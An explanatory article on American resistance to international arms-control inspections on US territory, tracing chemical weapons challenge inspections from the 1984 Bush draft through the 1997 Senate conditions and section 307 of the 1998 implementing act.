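# United States resistance to international inspections on its own territory

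## What counts as an international inspection, and how does the United States agree to one?

An international inspection is a visit to a site by officials of another state, or of an international body, to check that the host country is keeping an agreement. The United States has pressed other countries to accept intrusive inspections, but its record at home is mixed. It has limited some inspections, delayed others and rejected one inspection scheme, though it also let Soviet inspectors watch the gates of an American missile plant. Most of this history concerns chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It also bears on the newer question of whether the United States would admit international inspectors to the American laboratories that build advanced AI.

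An international inspection needs the host country's agreement, so the host can bargain over it. When American officials visit an American factory, they are carrying out domestic regulation, even if the rules come from a treaty. States also watch each other's missiles by satellite, but this is not an inspection because it requires no visit or permission.

### The kinds of inspection

Inspectors check what they find against a declaration, a state's formal report of the sites, materials and activities an agreement covers. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), for example, must report the location and contents of every chemical weapons store they have.

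A routine inspection is a scheduled or short-notice visit to a declared site and implies no accusation. For example, inspectors might visit a plant that has declared its output of a chemical with both commercial and military uses, and compare what they find with the declaration.

The weakness of routine inspections is that a country that cheats will not declare the site that matters. Iraq is the standard example. According to *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025), a catalogue by Congress's research arm, the Congressional Research Service, inspectors who entered Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War found a large secret nuclear weapons programme. Annual inspections of the country's declared facilities had almost entirely missed it.

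A challenge inspection is meant to close that gap. It is a short-notice inspection of any site, declared or not, at the request of one member state that suspects another of a breach: a government might suspect that a neighbour is filling shells with nerve agent in an unlisted warehouse, and ask for inspectors to go and look. "Short notice" is relative, though. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), a bulletin from the part of the Commerce Department that hosts chemical inspectors, sets out the timetable for an American site:

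- The governing council of the inspectorate has 12 hours to stop a frivolous or abusive request. That takes a three-quarters vote, and neither the accuser nor the United States takes part.
- The United States gets 12 hours' notice before the team lands at Washington Dulles airport.
- If the site is undeclared, the two sides may haggle over its boundary, for up to 72 hours after the team reaches it.
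- The team must get inside an undeclared site within 108 hours of landing, and then has at most 84 hours to work.

A challenge inspection can last eight days, and the host may have four and a half of them before inspectors enter the site. At a declared site, the wait can be as short as 27 hours. No challenge inspection had taken place anywhere by May 2006, when the bureau published this timetable.

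While the two sides argue, the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* allows inspectors to monitor the exits. They may log, photograph and film traffic, and inspect departing vehicles within limits. They may not search people or private cars leaving the site, so they are more likely to detect the removal of chemical drums than of items small enough to fit in a pocket.

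Portal monitoring is a permanent form of inspection in which inspectors live near a factory and check what leaves it, as Soviet inspectors did at a missile plant in Utah.

Managed access means negotiated limits on what inspectors may see at a site. A host might cover a machine unrelated to chemical weapons, or let the inspectors pick a few buildings at random instead of opening all of them. The annex also lets a host log off its computers and restrict sample analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. In return, the host must make "every reasonable effort" to show by other means that whatever it has covered does not violate the treaty, for instance by lifting part of the cover or letting inspectors look in from the doorway. A host may protect its national security and follow its own constitutional rules on searches, but it may not use either to hide a breach. Every member of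 the treaty has these protections, so a country can keep many secrets from inspectors and still comply fully.

### The agreements and the inspectors

The CWC, in force since April 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out inspections under the treaty, which covers civilian chemical plants as well as military sites. In the introduction to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (Thakur and Haru, 2006), Ramesh Thakur writes that nobody had previously contemplated monitoring private industry so deeply, and that American leadership in the negotiations was crucial to achieving it. The United States later limited these inspections.

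The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 bans biological and toxin weapons but has no inspectorate. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Senate Executive Report 104-33* (1996) noted that the treaty lacked verification provisions and that the Clinton administration was working with other countries to expand it, drawing on the chemical treaty's methods. Those talks produced a draft, the BWC protocol, that would have added declarations and visits, but the United States rejected it in 2001.

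The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, carries out international inspections of nuclear material. Its safeguards are the accounting, monitoring and inspections it uses to check that nobody diverts the material to weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, but does not require this of the five recognised nuclear powers. The United States, one of the five, accepts some safeguards under a voluntary offer that lets the agency choose civil facilities to inspect. After the failure in Iraq, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, an agreement that widens what a state reports and where inspectors may go. The American version contains a national security exclusion, which lets the United States exclude sensitive sites, activities and information from the agreement.

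The missile treaties with Moscow differed in that the two sides inspected each other directly, without an international body. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) lists the main ones. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated all ground-launched missiles of intermediate range, and the United States left it in 2019. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) of 1991 cut long-range forces, and New START followed in 2010. Russia announced in 2023 that it would take no further part in New START's inspections, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

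### How an inspection duty becomes American law

An American promise to admit inspectors passes through five stages, and somebody can add a limit at nearly all of them.

The executive branch first negotiates and signs the agreement. Mulligan (2023) explains in *International Law and Agreements*, a guide for members of Congress, that Presidents generally do not consult the Senate while they negotiate. At this stage, the United States can write protections such as managed access into the text for all parties, or reject the agreement, as it did with the BWC protocol.

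A signed treaty goes to the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, which may leave it there. As the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) explains, a treaty does not lapse when a Congress ends, so it can remain there for decades. The Senate voted down a treaty banning all nuclear tests in 1999, with 48 in favour and 51 against, and that treaty is still before the committee.

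If a treaty reaches the floor, senators vote on a resolution of ratification, the text by which the Senate gives its consent, often with conditions that bind the President. A simple majority can attach a condition, but the resolution itself needs two-thirds of the senators present. With all 100 voting, 51 can add a limit on inspectors and 34 can block the treaty. Supporters therefore have good reason to accept conditions they dislike to win the last few votes.

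The CWC went through a similar process. The United States signed it in January 1993, and four Senate committees held 13 hearings over three Congresses. Supporters postponed a floor vote in September 1996 because they were not sure they would win. According to the Congressional Research Service's November 2003 report *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the resolution that reached the floor in April 1997 carried 33 conditions. The White House and the Senate had agreed on 28 of them, and senators struck out the other five one by one. The Senate then approved the treaty 74 to 26, five days before it took effect.

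The Congressional Research Service's *Reservations, Understandings, Declarations, and Other Conditions to Treaties* (2022) distinguishes several types of conditions that the Senate can attach to a treaty. A reservation changes U.S. obligations under the treaty. An understanding states how the United States interprets a term. Other conditions set procedures, such as requiring the President to report to Congress. The Senate also attaches statements of opinion called "declarations", which are unrelated to the declarations that inspectors check. The President must accept all the conditions or decline to ratify the treaty.

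The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) forbids reservations to its main articles. The Senate asserted a right to make them anyway, the Arms Control Association reports, but did not use it. The Senate did, however, attach a condition that bars inspectors' samples from leaving the country for analysis. Under the international law of treaties, other countries may judge whether such a condition is a reservation by its effect rather than its name.

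The President ratifies the treaty. He signs a formal instrument, and the United States exchanges it with the other party or deposits it with the body that the treaty names. Once in force, the treaty binds the United States toward other countries, but it may have little force inside the United States. Many treaty provisions are not "self-executing", which means that American courts will not enforce them until Congress passes a statute. Lower courts have also held that a treaty alone cannot appropriate public money or create crimes.

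That statute is the implementing legislation. It needs a majority in both chambers, so this is the first step that requires the approval of the House of Representatives. For the CWC, the Senate passed a bill in May 1997, but the House adopted the same text only in October 1998, as part of a large budget law. For almost eighteen months the United States belonged to the treaty without the domestic law to carry it out. As Mulligan points out, a country in that position can be in default, since a missing statute is no excuse under international law. Legislators can also add limits that are not in the treaty, and for the CWC they gave the President a right to refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

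Agency rules come last and get the least attention. Commerce Department regulations set out what companies must declare each year and how a visit will run. When the OPCW announces a challenge inspection, the Bureau of Industry and Security faxes the site to ask for consent. If the owner refuses, the bureau helps the Justice Department seek a criminal warrant. An American host team stays with the inspectors throughout, negotiates the boundary of the site, and reviews records before the inspectors see them. Much of the inspectors' actual access therefore depends on officials who are little known outside the industry.

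### Treaties and executive agreements

Most international agreements the United States makes are executive agreements, which the President concludes without the Senate's advice and consent and therefore without a two-thirds vote. Mulligan cites an estimate that they make up more than 90% of the total. An executive agreement binds the United States under international law just as a treaty does. The President's authority to conclude one can come from ordinary legislation, an earlier treaty, or the President's own constitutional powers.

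The United States has usually made arms control agreements by treaty, partly because the Senate insists on it, but the law doesn't require this. *22 U.S.C. § 2573* bars the government from limiting American forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" except by treaty or by a further act of Congress. Congress used legislation to approve a 1972 interim agreement with the Soviet Union on strategic missiles. The Department of Justice's *Validity of Congressional-Executive Agreements that Substantially Modify the United States' Obligations* (1996) concluded that Congress can also authorise the President to change an existing arms control treaty substantially by executive agreement. Because the statute covers forces and armaments, it might not apply to an agreement that only opened civilian sites to inspectors.

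A President can also make a political commitment, which is not legally binding and may not require a vote. Such a commitment does not change domestic law, so officials could not use it to force a company to admit a foreign inspector. They would need the company's consent or authority under an existing statute.

### A scale of resistance

American conduct toward inspectors falls into five grades, from outright refusal to full acceptance.

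| Grade | What the United States does | Where it happens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting an agreement | Declines to join | Negotiation or the Senate vote | The BWC protocol |
| Exempting sites | Joins, but keeps some places off limits | Treaty text, Senate conditions or statute | The national security exclusion |
| Restricting access or samples | Admits inspectors, but narrows what they may see or take away | Senate conditions, statute or the host team | The ban on sending chemical samples abroad |
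| Delaying | Accepts the duty and carries it out late | Senate, Congress or agencies | The late chemical weapons statute |
| Accepting fully | Carries out the inspections as agreed | All stages | Soviet inspectors in Utah |

The grades are rough. A delay of several years may do more harm than a narrow exemption, and Congress is not always hostile when it is slow. Managed access that the treaty allows, such as covering a computer screen, counts as full acceptance. A restriction counts as resistance only when it goes beyond what every member may do. The President's right to refuse an inspection is harder to grade. It amounts to a power to exempt any site, but until at least 2006 no President had faced a challenge inspection.

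The United States has done all five. It helped design the most intrusive chemical inspections in the world, then restricted them at home. It signed a treaty that put Soviet inspectors outside an American missile plant, and fourteen years later it rejected the biological protocol. A general dislike of foreign inspectors would explain why it rejected the protocol, but not why it accepted Soviet ones.

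## How did Washington move from demanding inspections anywhere to wanting limits?

For most of the Cold War, Western governments demanded intrusive inspections in every disarmament agreement and said they posed no problem for open societies. The Soviet bloc called them a way to spy. Ian Kenyon's *Chemical Weapons in the Twentieth Century* (2000) traces how these positions shifted. By the early 1980s, Moscow could accept challenge inspections that the host was free to decline. In February 1984 it agreed that inspectors could watch the destruction of chemical weapons stocks, and two months later the United States asked for much more.

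### The offer of April 1984

On 18 April 1984, Vice President George Bush brought a draft treaty banning chemical weapons to the Conference on Disarmament, a forty-nation negotiating body in Geneva. A month earlier, the UN Secretary-General had confirmed the use of mustard gas and nerve agent in the Iran-Iraq War.

In his speech, recorded in the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Two Hundred and Sixtieth Plenary Meeting* (1984), Bush argued that chemical shells look like ordinary shells and that a nerve agent plant looks much like any other chemical plant. Inspectors could confirm that a country had destroyed its declared stocks, but the hard problem was undeclared stocks. He proposed an "open invitation", under which each member would open all its military sites, and any other site its government owned or controlled, to international inspection at short notice. He conceded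 that this openness "would come at a price" because it would expose some American secrets, but said his government was willing to accept that.

Under the proposal, a challenged country would have had no right to refuse an inspection. Amy Smithson writes in *Still Rudderless* (1999) that the proposal "truly shocked the international community". Until then, governments had checked arms control agreements with satellites and spies, and the two superpowers had not carried out even a routine inspection of each other's sites.

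The draft's inspection rights were narrower than "anywhere," however. According to Kenyon, the text allowed special inspections "at any time" at every site already under routine international inspection, and at every site that was military or that a government owned or controlled. Private American chemical plants and warehouses were therefore exempt unless they were already in the routine system. Because the Soviet state owned industry, the same terms covered every Soviet factory. Soviet critics asked whether private American industry would be open on equal terms, and it would have been only partly open. They had a point, since a private firm can make nerve agent as well as a state one can.

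The Soviet ambassador, Viktor Issraelyan, replied to Bush the same morning. He promised only to study the draft, as his delegation did with every document, and accused Washington of using talk about verification to delay a nuclear test ban. By July the American ambassador, Louis Fields, was blaming Moscow for rejecting the American ideas and offering none of its own. American sources told reporters that the Soviets might not want to give President Reagan a success in an election year, according to The Press' *Soviets dash U.S. chemical ban hopes* (1984). The talks were still stuck in June 1986, when the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Stall on Chemical Arms, U.S. Aides Say* named the Soviet refusal to accept short-notice inspections as a key obstacle. Douglas Feith, the Pentagon official who followed the talks, saw "not much prospect for progress".

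### Moscow accepts, and the costs become real

In 1986, Britain tried to break the deadlock by proposing that a country could refuse a challenge inspection only in exceptional circumstances, and would then have to offer another way to show that it was keeping the treaty. Moscow went further in 1987, as Mikhail Gorbachev opened up Soviet policy generally. His foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the conference that the Soviet Union would accept mandatory challenge inspections.

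The first American retreat came in the summer of 1987, in the talks on intermediate-range missiles. American negotiators had asked for the right to search suspect sites anywhere at short notice, but they withdrew the demand when the Soviets seemed likely to accept it. The official explanation was that the two sides had by then agreed to give up every missile of this class worldwide. A total ban is easier to check than a ceiling, because a single missile seen anywhere is a breach. This argument is reasonable, but the dropped provision would also have let Soviet inspectors into American plants and bases that had nothing to do with the missiles. The treaty that the two leaders signed in December limited inspectors to sites listed in advance.

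The demand lasted four years longer in the chemical weapons talks. The State Department's *Fact Sheet* (1988), a briefing paper from that November, describes the 1984 draft as still the basis for negotiations and the Soviets as more constructive. Meanwhile, the likely cost of the inspections to the United States was rising.

One reason was that negotiators had come to agree with the Soviet complaint about private industry. Kenyon writes that they saw how important privately owned plants could be in making chemical weapons, and concluded that inspecting only government property would not give anyone confidence, so inspectors needed the right to visit any site. Foreign inspectors might then arrive at any company in the United States, including firms with no connection to chemicals.

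The other reason was military secrecy. A review inside the United States raised the concern that chemical inspections would expose secrets in unrelated fields. This worry was vivid because the stealth aircraft had just become public after years as a "black" programme, one whose existence the government kept secret. An inspector sampling a hangar for traces of nerve agent might, with the right equipment, also learn what the aircraft's coating is made of.

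The chemical industry seems to have been less of an obstacle than the people protecting military secrets. Its leaders decided early that they had to be seen supporting a ban for public relations reasons, and governments consulted them throughout. They worried mainly about confidential business information, the trade secrets that an inspector might pass to a competitor. In September 1989 the Australian government brought officials and industry representatives together in Canberra to work on such problems.

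### Practice inspections and the British compromise

British officials ran the practice inspections that shaped the final treaty. They held six mock challenge inspections at places "of great security sensitivity", in Kenyon's words, to find out whether a host could let inspectors in and still keep its secrets. In 1990 Britain presented the resulting method, managed access, to the conference as a middle way between full entry and refusal.

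Exercises like these can show that the host protected its secrets, but they are less useful for judging whether inspectors would have caught a government that had spent weeks preparing to deceive them.

The United States was also gaining experience directly with the Soviet Union. At Jackson Hole, Wyoming, in September 1989, the two governments agreed to a two-phase trial. They would first exchange general data on their chemical weapons and visit some of each other's facilities, then exchange detailed data and send inspectors to check it. In June 1990, President Bush and Gorbachev signed an agreement to stop producing chemical weapons and cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each, with inspectors to confirm the cuts.

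These arrangements were useful, but they covered facilities connected with chemical weapons, where both sides expected visitors and could prepare. They did not test American officials' greatest worry, that a foreign team would arrive at short notice at a secret site that had nothing to do with chemical weapons. Even these easier inspections were slow to arrange. Baker Spring of the Heritage Foundation, in *The Chemical Weapons Convention: A Bad Deal for America* (1996), notes that the two governments missed their December 1990 deadline for agreeing on inspection procedures, and that the 1990 agreement had still not taken effect when he wrote.

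### The retreat of 1991

The Gulf War of early 1991, in which coalition troops faced an Iraqi army with chemical weapons, gave the talks new momentum. On 13 May Bush announced that the United States would destroy its entire chemical arsenal and never use such weapons, even in retaliation. Until then Washington had wanted to keep a reserve stock.

The same year, the United States gave up its demand for unrestricted inspections. The British techniques alone had not satisfied the critics, so the United States, Britain, Australia and Japan jointly proposed keeping challenge inspections but adding further safeguards for the host. Kenyon reports that some delegations saw this as a retreat from the "anytime, anywhere" ideal. Spring, who opposed the treaty and thought it impossible to verify adequately, agreed. He considered the change a unilateral American concession and wrote that, together with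 the May announcement, it sped up the negotiations.

Bush's 1984 draft survived all this in outline, with only its best-known provision changed by September 1991. That month the GAO's *Arms Control* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, still described the draft convention as based on the American proposal.

The four-country proposal became the basis of the final text, which the conference completed in September 1992. A challenged country still may not refuse an inspection. Masahiko Asada, a professor of international law, points out in Thakur and Haru that no type of site is exempt and that there is no limit on how many inspections a country may request or receive. The voting rule also favours the accuser. Stopping an inspection requires three-quarters of all members of the governing council, not only those voting, so a member who abstains or stays away in effect votes for the inspection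 to go ahead.

The host's protections apply mostly once the team has arrived. If the two sides cannot agree on the boundary of the site, the host has the final say. Inside the boundary, managed access applies, and in exceptional cases the host may admit only individual inspectors to a room. The host may also restrict sample analysis to listed chemicals, which deals with the problem of the aircraft coating. After the inspection, the council considers whether the accuser abused its right to request one and, if so, whether it should bear some of the cost.

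The final treaty opens more places to inspectors than the 1984 draft did, but lets them see less in each. It covers the private sites that Bush's draft left out, and it includes protections for the host that the United States required in return for its support. Whether that was a good trade depends on how hosts behave. Kenyon expected political pressure to make hosts show convincingly that they had nothing to hide, even if they covered many of their machines. But a host determined to cheat may be willing to accept that pressure.

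Washington still supported some challenge inspections. It had accepted a form of them in the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, and START I, signed in 1991, allowed the inspection of certain suspect sites. But it no longer wanted other countries to have an unlimited right to inspect any American site.

### Did Washington expect Moscow to refuse?

A cynical account holds that the 1984 offer was a bluff, and that American officials proposed inspections they would never have tolerated because they were sure Moscow would say no, then backed away once it said yes. The Soviets made a similar charge at the time. A Soviet account reproduced by the Marxists Internet Archive describes the American draft as a device for preventing progress, launched after months of noisy propaganda. Bush had heard such accusations before he spoke in Geneva, and he told the delegates that the accusations saddened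 him.

Declassified documents give the charge some support. *CBW Arms Control*, a September 1981 strategy paper from the CIA's files, calls the chance of a comprehensive ban in the foreseeable future "remote at best". It blames Soviet intransigence and argues that the United States needed an effective chemical deterrent, partly to negotiate from strength. In January 1982 Reagan approved a policy of supporting a ban as an "eventual objective" while letting the separate talks with Moscow lapse.

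An undated study by government specialists, in the Reagan Library's *Treaties & Agreements*, describes that policy and sets out a milder inspection scheme than the one Bush offered. A country would have to admit inspectors to its declared weapons stores and production plants but could refuse them anywhere else, in which case the matter would go to the UN Security Council. If the study came before the 1984 draft, as seems likely, the White House chose to demand more than its own specialists had recommended. It may have done so because a bold offer would look good whether or not anyone accepted it.

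Reagan's 1984 directive, *US Initiative to Ban Chemical Weapons*, fits that motive in one respect. In it he ordered a campaign to win support for both the treaty and a programme to modernise American chemical weapons. A generous treaty offer could make the new weapons easier to defend in Congress, because the administration could argue that the United States had tried to ban chemical weapons and the Soviets had refused.

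But neither the directive nor Bush's speech predicts a refusal. In the directive, Reagan also told officials to develop a programme for examining security measures that could protect sensitive sites, unrelated to chemical weapons, from short-notice inspections. He would hardly have needed this if the demand were purely a bluff, and it shows that his government knew in 1984, at least in outline, that inspectors might see things they should not. The later timing fits the theory only in part. In the missile talks the United States dropped its demand as Soviet acceptance became likely, much as the theory would predict, but in the chemical talks it kept its demand for about four years after Shevardnadze's speech.

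The rival explanation is that officials understood the drawbacks only later. Washington certainly moved fast. In January 1984 Secretary of State George Shultz announced in Stockholm that an American draft was coming. The Washington Post reported that the announcement had surprised Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, whose department ran most of the sites at risk. The administration's press guidance was to say it knew nothing about this. The National Security Council was due to review the text on 29 March, according to the notice for its *NSC Meeting on Chemical Weapons (CW) Arms Control* (1984), and Bush presented it less than three weeks later. Reagan had already decided to open sensitive sites when officials were to examine what protection those sites would need, and his order on security measures put off this work, the hardest part, until after the offer.

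The two explanations overlap more than their supporters tend to admit. If officials thought a treaty unlikely, they had little reason to work out in detail what foreign inspectors might see at an aircraft plant. They could make the offer sincerely, in that they would have welcomed Soviet acceptance, without having worked out what the United States would have to give up. When the Soviets did accept, officials had to work that out, and the American position changed. This seems the most likely reading, though it rests on inference. The most useful evidence may be in the specialists' study, in a passage on the 1982 policy, where a censor has blacked out the rest of a sentence that begins "it was recognized that, for the foreseeable future".

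## What limits did the United States put on chemical weapons inspections?

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which negotiators finished in 1992, lets a country protect its secrets during a challenge inspection but does not let it turn the inspectors away. In 1998, Congress gave the President the power to turn them away. American law also forbids inspectors to send chemical samples to laboratories abroad. The Senate attached the sample ban to the treaty as a condition, but the power to refuse inspections comes from the 1998 law, although people often describe both as Senate conditions.

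### How a challenge inspection should run

Under the treaty, members should try to resolve doubts about each other by talking before they request an inspection. A government with doubts about another can ask it for an explanation and must receive one within ten days. It can also ask the Executive Council, the OPCW's governing body, to obtain one. Members can skip these steps and request an inspection straight away. *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, gives the rules in full.

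The accusing country sends its request to the Council and the OPCW's Director-General at the same time. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the part of the treaty's annex that covers procedure, requires the accusing country to name the provisions it thinks the other country has broken and provide the information behind its suspicion. It must also identify the site as precisely as it can, with a diagram and map coordinates, and draw a boundary at least 10 metres outside any building.

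The Council has only a slim chance of blocking the inspection. According to the Congressional Research Service, it has 41 members, so the required three-quarters majority is 31 votes. If the accuser and the accused both have seats, all 31 votes must come from the other 39 members within 12 hours. Meanwhile, the Director-General keeps preparing the team, which cannot include a national of either country. The accuser can propose an observer. The host may refuse the observer, but the final report will record the refusal.

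Once the team lands, the host has 24 hours to accept the boundary or propose another. The alternative must include everything inside the original, so the host cannot use it to exclude a building. The host must bring the team to the boundary within 36 hours of landing. Up to 72 hours of negotiation can follow, which makes up the rest of the 108-hour limit at an undeclared site. While they wait, the inspectors may work in a strip 50 metres wide outside the boundary, where they can point instruments inward and take samples of air, soil and effluent.

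Before the inspectors go in, the host briefs them and can point out rooms and equipment it considers sensitive. The inspectors write a plan of what they want to see and negotiate over it under managed access, starting with the least intrusive methods where possible. Afterwards they report the facts and assess how much access and cooperation the host gave them. The Director-General promptly sends the report to every member, so other governments will know if the host kept much of its plant covered. The Council then considers whether the host broke the treaty and can recommend action to the full membership.

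### The Senate fight of 1997

By 1996 Jesse Helms of North Carolina, the treaty's most determined opponent, chaired the Senate committee that controlled it. *The Battle to Obtain U.S. Ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Krepon, Smithson and Parachini, 1997) is the fullest account of the fight. All three worked for organisations that wanted the treaty, so their account of its opponents is not neutral.

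In September 1996, with a vote due, the former defence secretary Caspar Weinberger gave senators a list of more than fifty former Reagan and Bush officials who opposed the treaty. They argued that it was neither global nor verifiable, and that it would burden American industry with costly inspections. Two days later Bob Dole, the Republican candidate for president, warned his former colleagues against "illusory" arms control, and the White House withdrew the treaty.

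On 31 October Hungary became the 65th country to ratify, which meant that the treaty would take effect on 29 April 1997 with or without the United States. The deadline let supporters warn of the embarrassment of staying out, but it also let opponents demand more in return for their votes. Helms refused to let the treaty leave his committee, and in March he produced 21 conditions that he considered essential. Trent Lott, the Republican leader in the Senate, had set up a task force of nine Republicans, most of them hostile or sceptical, to bargain with the White House. Joseph Biden, the senior Democrat on the committee, bargained with Helms separately.

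The White House also made concessions unrelated to chemical weapons. It agreed to fold the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency into the State Department, part of a reorganisation Helms had long wanted, and gave his committee a strong say over American debts to the United Nations.

On 23 April, the first day of debate, Dole changed his mind and said that the 28 agreed conditions had improved the treaty. The conditions did not change its text. Clinton then promised Lott in writing that he would be prepared to withdraw if other countries abused the treaty's articles on trade and assistance, which critics feared would help spread chemical weapons. Lott said the country was "marginally better off" inside the treaty and voted for it. Republicans voted 29 to 26 in favour.

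Only two of the five conditions that the Senate struck out concerned inspections. They would have required the President to bar inspectors from certain countries in advance and to certify high confidence that the treaty was verifiable. The Senate removed each by a vote of 56 to 44, the closest margins of the five. The other three concerned the trade and assistance articles and whether to wait until Russia, China and several hostile states had ratified.

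The sample ban passed as number 18 of the 28 agreed conditions, without a separate vote, and it is unclear who wanted it. In his essay for the volume, Michael Krepon describes it as mainly a concession that National Security Council staff offered before Republicans had insisted on it. Amy Smithson writes in hers that Senate staff insisted on the ban as extra protection for trade and security information. Both may be right, if the White House offered the ban and Senate staff then refused to drop it. Smithson adds that staff on both sides rejected suggestions to reword the ban or vote on it separately.

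### Which limit sits where

The President may deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States if he determines that the inspection "may pose a threat" to the country's national security interests. This provision was section 307 of a bill to put the Chemical Weapons Convention into American law, which the Senate passed on 23 May 1997, less than a month after approving the treaty. The Congressional Record's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1997* (1997) contains the bill's text and the debate. The provision remained section 307 in the final Act of 1998 and is now section 6727 of the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*.

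The Congressional Research Service's summary of the Senate's conditions includes nothing like this power. The confusion is understandable, since the Senate produced both texts within a month and even the people involved mixed up the section numbers. Biden called the provision section 401 in the debate, and the research service calls it section 237, its number in a House bill with almost the same wording.

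| Limit | Senate resolution, April 1997 | Implementation Act, October 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| The President may refuse an inspection | None | Section 307 |
| No samples to laboratories abroad | Condition 18 | Section 304(f)(1) |
| A warrant if the owner refuses entry | Condition 28 | Section 305 |
| No reports or routine inspections for weaker chemical mixtures | None | Section 402 |
| No reports or routine inspections for certain by-products in waste | None | Section 403 |

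The ban on sending samples abroad is in both the statute and the Senate's condition, so it would be harder to remove than section 307. Congress could repeal section 307 with an ordinary bill, but repealing the statutory sample ban would leave the Senate's condition in place. Under the statute, which is more detailed than the condition, the plant's owner decides whether its own staff or the inspectors take the sample.

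The mixture rule in section 402 affects ordinary industry. The treaty sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists, and the third includes phosgene, a gas used as a weapon in the First World War that also has large commercial uses. The Act exempts a mixture from reporting and routine inspection if it contains less than 80% of a chemical on the third list. Smithson reports that American officials and industry had informally agreed with other governments on a 30% threshold.

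The Act also requires an FBI agent to accompany every inspection team and bars employees of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies from doing so, presumably to keep weapons inspections from turning into pollution inspections. The month before, the Senate had refused to impose an outright ban on inspectors from certain countries. The Act instead lists factors for the President to consider when deciding whether to object to an individual inspector, including any risk to the country's "economic well-being", and no court may review his objection.

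Elsewhere in the Act, Congress put research, pricing and personnel data off limits to inspectors "unless required by the Convention", so the treaty takes precedence if the two conflict. Section 307 has no such clause, only an opening phrase about acting consistently with the goal of eliminating chemical weapons.

### Would a refusal break the treaty?

If the President refused a challenge inspection outright, the United States would almost certainly violate the Chemical Weapons Convention. Article IX gives every member the right to an inspection of any facility or location in another member's territory, and each member "shall permit" it. Only the Executive Council can stop an inspection.

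The best textual argument for a refusal is the annex's provision that the host may take measures "necessary to protect national security", but this right is "under managed access", so it applies only once the host has let the inspectors in, as it must within the 108 hours. The official American commentary, the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production*, describes the annexes as equally binding as the articles.

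The treaty's drafting history also suggests that the negotiators deliberately left out a right to refuse inspections. Britain proposed such a right in 1986, but the final treaty does not contain it, even though it does let a host country refuse the accusing country's observer.

The United States could not defend section 307 as a reservation. A country makes reservations when it joins a treaty, and Congress passed this law eighteen months after the United States had joined. Even a timely reservation would have failed, because Article XXII forbids reservations to the treaty's articles. According to Krepon and colleagues, negotiators wrote that rule to stop members from using provisos to block challenge inspections. Section 307 therefore changes American law but not the country's duty under the treaty. American courts follow a statute when it conflicts with an older treaty, so a President who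 used the power could be acting lawfully under American law while putting the country in breach of the treaty.

Biden told the Senate that denying an inspection would violate the treaty "with few exceptions", but he did not list them. One might be a case where the President keeps inspectors out of a single building and proves by other means that it holds no chemical weapons. That amounts to managed access, and section 307's opening phrase gives a cautious President some support for reading his power so narrowly. The law itself probably does not breach the treaty either, since it says the President "may" deny an inspection and does not require him to.

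Although most of the argument about Section 307 concerns challenge inspections, the section covers any request to inspect, so a President could also invoke it to refuse a routine visit to a declared chemical plant. The Congressional Research Service notes that the treaty has no provision for denying any inspection.

It is less clear that Article XXII forbids the sample ban. The treaty's sampling rules are in the annex, where the article forbids only reservations that are incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. A defender of the ban could argue that a country does not defeat that purpose if it admits inspectors, lets them take samples and offers a good laboratory at home.

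Inspectors are limited in what they can find out on the spot. Their portable instrument checks a sample against a database of known chemicals, which Smithson reported in 1999 was incomplete. A negative result could mean that the sample was harmless or that the chemical was missing from the database. A full laboratory can work out the structure of whatever chemicals are present. Without a laboratory that other governments trust, testing a suspicious sample might not resolve the suspicion.

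### The argument over the limits

Supporters of the treaty came to call these the "treaty-breaking" provisions, and objected mainly to the precedent they set. Biden argued in the Congressional Record that even if no President ever used section 307, its presence in the law would encourage other countries to refuse inspections too, and he predicted that China would seize on it. He voted for the bill anyway, hoping to fix it before it became law, but Congress enacted the language unchanged. How much harm the provisions have done depends partly on whether other countries copied the United States.

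Senator Pete Domenici, a Republican from New Mexico, praised the bill in 1997. Smithson reports that a year later Domenici told the Senate that a power nobody meant to use "merely opens the door for other nations to follow our lead". José Bustani, who headed the OPCW's inspectorate, said restrictions on inspections would "seriously undermine" the treaty's implementation.

Hardly anybody defended section 307 in the 1997 debate. Orrin Hatch, who steered the bill through the Senate, gave three reasons to support it: compensation for property lost through inspections, warrants, and protection for business secrets. He did not mention the President's power to refuse an inspection. The arguments for that power come mostly from Smithson's account, though she rejects them. She reports that some officials called the provision boilerplate, useful against a frivolous request, while others thought it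 harmless because no President would ever invoke it. She answers that the treaty already punishes abuse of the right to request inspections, and that the provision sets a precedent even if no President uses it.

Section 307 has a better defence than the ones she reports. If a hostile government named a factory that builds secret aircraft, the United States would have 12 hours to find 31 governments willing to call the request abusive, and some of them might welcome its embarrassment. If it failed, it would have to rely on covers and locked doors to protect secrets that might matter more than its reputation for keeping this treaty. A President might then refuse the inspection whatever the statute said, and section 307 at least means that he would be breaking only the treaty and not American law as well.

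Congress could have limited section 307 to abusive requests, or required the President to offer other evidence that the site was clean, but did neither. "May pose a threat" is a low standard, and a President could probably meet it for any important military site, including one where the accuser had good grounds for suspicion.

Another of the 28 conditions obliges the United States to seek a challenge inspection urgently when it has "persuasive information" that another country is cheating, even though the President can refuse such an inspection on American territory.

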